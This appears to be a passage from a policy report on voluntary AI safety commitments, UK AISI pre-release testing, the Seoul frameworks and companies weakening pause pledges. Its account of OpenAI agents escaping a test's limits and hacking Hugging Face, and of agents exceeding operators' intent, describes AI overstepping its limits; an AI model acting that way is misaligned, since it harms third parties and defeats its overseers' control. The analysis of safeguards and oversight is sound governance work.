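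By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. It left up another set of Biden-era commitments, on sexual images made with AI. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed the deletion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). So Anthropic, the second-highest scorer in the study by Wang and colleagues, did not formally withdraw, but it made its promises harder to find, which weakened the practice for which they had praised it.

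Anthropic still publishes an account of its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026. In it, the company links its testing, security and reporting to later agreements, including a G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Much of the account overlaps with the 2023 list. Anthropic tests models before release, has CAISI and AISI examine them, runs bug bounties and publishes a system card with each new model family. It also describes model access controls that include validating each user, which is more specific than the statement for which it lost a point in the scoring study. These practices now serve several commitments and some legal duties, so Anthropic's continuing them is weak evidence that the 2023 promises still influence the company.

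The promises should still be in force under their own terms, because Congress has passed no law on substantially the same issues and the executive order covered only a few of those issues while it lasted. But the clause on duration does not specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a state or European law on testing and reporting has replaced the corresponding promises, and it is unclear from the text whether the other promises would then remain in force.

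## Britain's reliance on companies to submit models for testing

The White House commitments left companies to test their own models and decide what to publish. That same year, Britain asked for early access to the models so officials could judge the risks themselves. Its testers depended on companies to submit the models, and in 2026 it became clear that they also depended on the US government.

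### The Bletchley Park agreement

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. On 2 November, the second day of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, including the United States, backed a statement on safety testing, along with the European Union and developers such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not join the testing statement.

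Sunak called the statement a landmark agreement to test new models before their release, but its wording was more cautious. Governments and companies recognised that both had a role in testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries. They also planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where companies would deploy the models.

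The statement didn't specify which models companies would submit, how early, for how long or with what safeguards removed. It also left open what would happen if testers found something dangerous. It didn't require any company to give a model to the British institute in particular. The wording about models developed within a government's own country gave the main role to the US government, because most of the leading developers are American, although few people seem to have noticed this at the time.

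The UK Government's summary as chair recorded that summit participants expected considerably more powerful models the following year and saw only a narrow window for action. But Sunak did not threaten to legislate. He had said before the summit that he would not rush to regulate, and his government kept to its policy of having existing regulators apply five general principles to AI. Because legislation was unlikely, companies had little reason to accept a burdensome form of testing.

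### The 2024 dispute over access

By the following spring it was unclear whether companies were keeping the agreement. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading labs had not given the institute access to their models before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also had practical questions that were not covered in the Bletchley statement, such as which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen to the findings.

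In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its last report before the general election. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. The committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access, and considered any refusal a breach of the summit agreement. But it still thought the government's sector-by-sector approach to regulating AI was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

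A breach would have been hard to prove because the text set no terms of access. No public record showed which companies had submitted which models, so the committee had to ask ministers for the names. British parliamentarians had a clearer complaint in 2025, when they accused Google of breaking a more specific promise it had made at the Seoul summit.

Access did improve. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, though not all of them before release. The threat of legislation may have helped, since Labour had won the July 2024 election with a promise to regulate. But the institute was also hiring experienced researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements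 with the American institute in August 2024, so the timing alone doesn't show that the threat worked.

The tests gave ministers information they could not have got from system cards alone. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited AISI's results from May 2026. The length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most recent models were well above that trend. On that trend alone, an institute limited to models five months behind the newest would be testing systems that could reliably complete tasks only half as long.

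### The law that Labour promised

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, but its legislative programme included no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said legislation within the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body.

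In February 2025 the press reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June Kyle said he wanted a more comprehensive bill, which delayed it until 2026 at the earliest. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the AI minister began his reply by discussing economic growth, new AI growth zones and researchers' access to computing power, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). Keir Starmer's government also worked on making testing compulsory, but the work lapsed before ministers published a bill.

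After Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, he closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill. Narayan now answers to the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. He also attends cabinet, so the change did not simply downgrade AI. But within two years of the manifesto, responsibility for its promise had passed to a new prime minister and another department.

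Labour had won a majority of 174 seats, so ministers could have passed a law, but they repeatedly chose to postpone it. Each postponement gave companies a reason to lower their estimate of p0, the chance of a law if they did nothing. By 2026, companies had little reason to fear that refusing a test would lead to a law.

### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that it offers only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. AISI had not tested it. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and that the company had given access to similar American organisations. Less than six weeks earlier, Anthropic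 had updated its public account of its voluntary commitments, which lists AISI among the bodies that test its models.

In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was thinking about new statutory requirements, and requested an answer by 18 September.

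Three days later Narayan told Parliament about several cases that summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported such incidents. Testing a powerful agent therefore carries some risk, and a company or foreign government could cite that risk to justify limiting who runs the tests.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls the request the second blow to the institute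 in a month.

Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, sets out the explanations that each side gave:

- **The White House.** A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the companies were American and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.
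- **Anthropic.** The company's launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It declined to comment on the reported request.
- **OpenAI.** The company declined to comment.
- **Britain.** AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

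More broadly, British officials feared that only the US government would review frontier AI in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

Public evidence does not show who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have been following an American instruction, or it may have chosen to be cautious after June, when the US used export controls to stop foreigners from using the company's two most advanced models. If the official was right that the policy applied to every new model, it may have been in force before 1 September. But AISI had tested earlier models before their release. In those cases, American agencies may have finished testing first, or the policy may have been less strict in practice.

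The request was for American testing to come first, which did not rule out British testing afterwards. But a company may release a model soon after the US review, leaving AISI no time to test it before release. AISI can still test the model once it is on sale, although it may have to use the public version with its safeguards in place, and its advice would come too late to affect the release.

The institute kept some access. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December the institute had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the institute keeps Britain informed about American and Chinese progress but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

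### The October clause and the Commons report

In October the government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services. The clause would give it some of the powers it has gone without since Bletchley. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, Smith (2026) says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

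The clause would work through the supply chain, so if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith accepts that AI creates real risks and that government should help to reduce them. She mainly objects that ministers introduced such a wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it.

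As described, the clause would give ministers a discretionary power over some suppliers, but developers would have no general duty to submit every frontier model before release. A discretionary power can influence companies even if ministers rarely use it. Once Parliament has approved the power, ministers can act without another bill, so the threat is more credible than a manifesto promise.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had just begun its own inquiry. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with AISI. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, said Parliament could not leave companies free to "unleash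 dangers they cannot control".

The committee published its first report on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers could not easily dismiss its conclusions as opposition politics. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. There are no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk.
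2. The government has no statutory powers of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and companies' own use of models before release are too weak.
5. Companies do not have to show evidence of safety before release.
6. Companies do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
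9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee praises AISI's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. It concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or that companies will disclose incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Mythos 5.1 episode had just demonstrated the problem with access. Unresolved disagreement may be more serious, because a tester with full access but no power to stop a release can only advise against it. The second and seventh gaps therefore both have to be closed for testing to prevent harm.

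The committee does not think a single law would be enough. It recommends combining targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had reached a similar view in September. It found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it, and complained that the law did not target the companies that create AI systems.

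### Reynolds's case against a testing law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on pre-release testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin reports that he argued Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass one alone. He described much of the AI race as competition between the US and China, and said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

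Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Like Reynolds, his committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the US and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Byrne and Reynolds disagree about whether companies would rather comply than leave the British market.

Some evidence supports Byrne. Smith, who opposes the October clause, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules for these models and Britain does not, yet the difference is only four percentage points. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and the figures do not separate the effect of AI law from that of privacy or competition law.

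The events of September both strengthen and weaken Reynolds's argument. They strengthen it because an American request not to share models could mean that no US lab would obey a British testing law, even one it could otherwise afford. For example, a lab that earns $60 million a year in Britain would stay if complying cost $10 million, but it would leave if complying also meant defying the White House and putting $500 million of business at risk. The events weaken the argument because Britain lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without having passed any such law, so refraining from legislation does not secure access either.

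Byrne's proposal has a gap too, because a law that applied to AI sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic initially offered it only to organisations in the US. Someone could still have used the model to attack British computer systems from abroad. The law would work better for widely sold models, because the companies selling them would have British revenue to lose.

Testing could also become normal in other ways. Constantin notes that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree international rules, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. An international agreement would meet Reynolds's objection that one country cannot act alone.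 But it would need US consent, and the US government had just asked its companies to make British testers wait.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, two days before Reynolds's interview, the Ditchley Foundation published another voluntary text, a set of AI principles. The foundation is a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who attended. The foundation then led confidential talks on the principles. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace on the day it published them.

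The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the ten principles as values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress but call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability where the stakes are highest. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and create opportunities in work and education. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

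Some of the supporting text is more specific. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom, must stay with a human. But none of the ten headline principles mentions testing models before release, which was the subject of the Bletchley statement, so a company could endorse prudence at the frontier and still refuse to submit a model to AISI.

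News reports differ on whether the companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) says that companies agreed to the principles. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says only that the guidelines were developed with the companies.

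The accounts closest to the drafting do not mention a signing. The Ditchley Foundation says that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies helped develop the principles. D'Cruz (2026) reports in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* that the King's Foundation, the charity based at Dumfries House, also thanks those who contributed. Faisal says that the five-page document has no list of signatories.

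The companies therefore probably did not sign anything. Their employees helped to write the principles, and some publicly endorsed them. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said "we welcome" the principles, and Hassabis called them an important contribution to the global debate. Critics can quote these statements if OpenAI or Google DeepMind acts against the principles, but welcoming the principles is a weaker commitment than promising to follow them. The other companies committed to even less if they only helped with the drafting.

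## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the company policies that followed

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit, Britain and South Korea hosted a second one in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set limits on severe risk, publish them in a frontier safety framework, and stop work on any model it couldn't keep within those limits. Neither the White House commitments nor the Bletchley statement had specified what a company should do after a bad test result.

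### What the companies signed

The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Seven are based outside the United States. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, which brought the total to 20.

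AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. The signers agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each framework had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and describe what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the signers "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds.

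Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so a company could keep the promise by setting them very high. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give reasons. Under paragraph VIII, they must explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company with no outside testers could comply by saying it has none.

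The signers also affirmed a list of existing practices that matches the White House commitments almost item by item. This extended those commitments to companies such as Naver and Zhipu that had never agreed to them.

Nobody threatened the signers with a law. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The commitments include no penalty and no body to check compliance. Signing required little change from the leading labs, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of the kind the commitments call for.

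### How a framework works

Anthropic's rule on weapons is a good example because the company has actually had to apply it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes the wording of the threshold. Under the version of the policy in force in May 2025, the procedure was roughly this:

1. **Set a threshold.** Anthropic called this one CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
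2. **Test the model.** For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate work involved in acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions.
3. **Compare the results with the threshold.** When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. It decided to act as if it had.
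4. **Apply the safeguards.** Reaching CBRN-3 required a package that Anthropic called ASL-3. One part was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Another was stronger protection of the model weights against theft.
5. **Stop if the safeguards are not ready.** Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until they were.

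The third step has proved harder than its designers expected. In its account of a later revision, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

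A company can also revise a safeguard shortly before it has to meet it. According to Anthropic's version history, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month ASL-3 took effect. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what the company could defend against, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

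According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and it judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher as a result. Outsiders could read the policy throughout that time, but they learned about the gap only when Anthropic disclosed it.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signers

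By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most met the deadline, several by only a few days, and xAI's framework was still a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing.

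METR's December 2025 comparison still counted 12 companies with published policies, and it recorded which policies included conditions for halting deployment or development. Together with the list of signers that had not published a policy, it shows where every signer stood at the end of 2025.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Signers |
|---|---|
| Conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
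| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Framework with neither condition | Cohere |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Six of the 20 companies had a policy that covered both halves of the promise not to "develop or deploy". The table slightly understates what Magic's and Nvidia's policies cover, since a company that halts development will normally have nothing to deploy. It overstates some other policies, because METR recorded whether a condition was present, even if it was vague.

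The Midas Project (2025) used a stricter test and reported, a week after the Paris summit, that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something by then.

The companies that missed the deadline have mostly stayed silent. A count from March 2026 was still 12. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it advised Mistral to publish a full one. No government appears to have penalised any of these companies.

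The promise may have had more effect on the companies in the middle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google needed no prompting, so the Seoul commitments could have produced at most nine frameworks. The rush of publications just before the summit suggests that the deadline produced some of them. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a named document by a set date, but they had no similar way to check most of the White House promises.

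### What the frameworks are worth

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was Anthropic's 34%, the lowest was Cohere's 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. Companies could thus do much better by adopting practices that others already use.

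| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices scored poorly, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

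The finding that matters most for the Seoul promise on thresholds is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development. Nobody can check whether a risk is "acceptable" in the way an airline regulator can check whether an engine meets a stated failure rate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may serve better as internal tools for companies than as a way to hold them to account.

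They scored documents, so a company with careful practices and a poor policy would do badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected public material up to 3 June and sent companies a survey. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts judged companies against absolute standards and chose their own weights.

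The Future of Life Institute's scorecard uses the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. These are the overall results and the grades for three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
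| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba still scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which both signed, so a signature alone is weak evidence about a company.

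The grades depend heavily on who is on the panel. Two of its members, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have warned publicly about extinction from AI, and a panel with other worries might have graded existential safety less severely. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, and like the ranking in Stelling and colleagues, it puts Anthropic first.

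The institute notes that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. By 2026, California, New York and the EU had begun to make such frameworks a legal requirement for the largest developers.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-documented accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model and described it as its most capable so far, but published no model card. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics saw this as a violation of both the White House and Seoul commitments.

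Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. It had little detail on safety tests and did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers", according to background notes by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Neither the update nor the technical reports from the next two months identified the testers.

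In July, a member of the British parliament asked the government for its view of Google's compliance. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied, without threatening any consequence, that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers.

On 29 August the group's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) carried the names of 63 parliamentarians and called the release a "troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to do three things:

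- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for its safety reports on all future models
- state, for each release, which governments and independent testers had taken part, and when

About a dozen of the signatories were members of the House of Commons. The rest were peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories did not threaten to legislate, and would not have had the votes to do so.

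Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) added that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But Google told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after its release on 25 March.

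The case that Google broke its promises is strongest for paragraph VIII, which requires a company to explain what role outsiders played, even if they played none. Google didn't do so when it released the model, and it declined to answer when journalists asked whether governments had been involved. By the end of August it had named AISI, so it arguably complied five months late.

The case on testing before release is weaker. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could have complied by testing the model thoroughly on its own. The deadline for publication is the least clear, because the Seoul text requires public transparency but sets no date for any particular model. Google's "experimental" label would not have helped it much, since anyone could use the model, but the commitments do not define deployment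 either.

In their three demands, the parliamentarians in effect ask for the definitions that the Seoul text lacks. If the text had included them, the argument about Gemini could have ended in April.

### OpenAI and Anthropic change their promises to stop

In April 2025, while Google was facing criticism over its model card, OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The company still promised not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. But it added a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

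The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, then announce the adjustment and check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause less alarming than it first looks, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

A real argument for such a clause is that a second company prevents little harm by withholding a model that helps novices make a biological weapon if a similar one is already freely available. But the clause also lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Each further release adds only a little risk compared with what is already on sale, so every company can justify its own release even as the total risk rises.

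Anthropic already had a clause of this kind. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In 2023 a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, broadened this to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

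Few readers noticed the footnote, because the main text was so firm. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind the models. In later versions, which Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

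Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that language, so Anthropic no longer promises to pause development. The new version divides safeguards into those the company will maintain whatever its rivals do, including ASL-3, and "industry-wide recommendations" that the company thinks every developer should follow. It moved protection of model weights against state-level thieves to the second group. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

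Williams and Freund describe the change as a different starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong ones, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, as in the case of biology, so crossing one did not persuade anyone else to act. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had not acted on safety. Third, one company may be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report's finding that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

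The second reason was that Anthropic no longer expected strong enough regulation soon. In 2023 it had hoped that its policy would inform laws binding everyone, and to some extent it did, in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic wanted rules strong enough to remove the disadvantage of being careful. One lab's restraint does not make its rivals' models safer, so without a law that binds them too, a promise to pause puts the lab at a greater disadvantage and achieves less.

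Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was making commitments it could not undo.

That impression is the critics' main complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that it itself found reasonable. He still credited the company for saying so openly, which he preferred to its silently breaking the promise later.

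Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later became somewhat more favorable. They see three choices for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. But they also think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to lobby harder for strong regulation than it has.

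Anthropic's treatment of one threshold gives the sceptics some support. Its old policy required it to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks from any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold to a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. The change came when Anthropic's models were close to the old threshold, though the company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same ground.

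It is unclear whether Anthropic's rewrite of its policy breaks the Seoul commitments, and no one has the authority to decide. Anthropic published its reasons, as the clause on changes requires. But that clause covers changes to how a company meets the commitments, and the promise not to develop or deploy above the threshold is itself a commitment. On a strict reading, Anthropic cannot remove it by editing its own policy.

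The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

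On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

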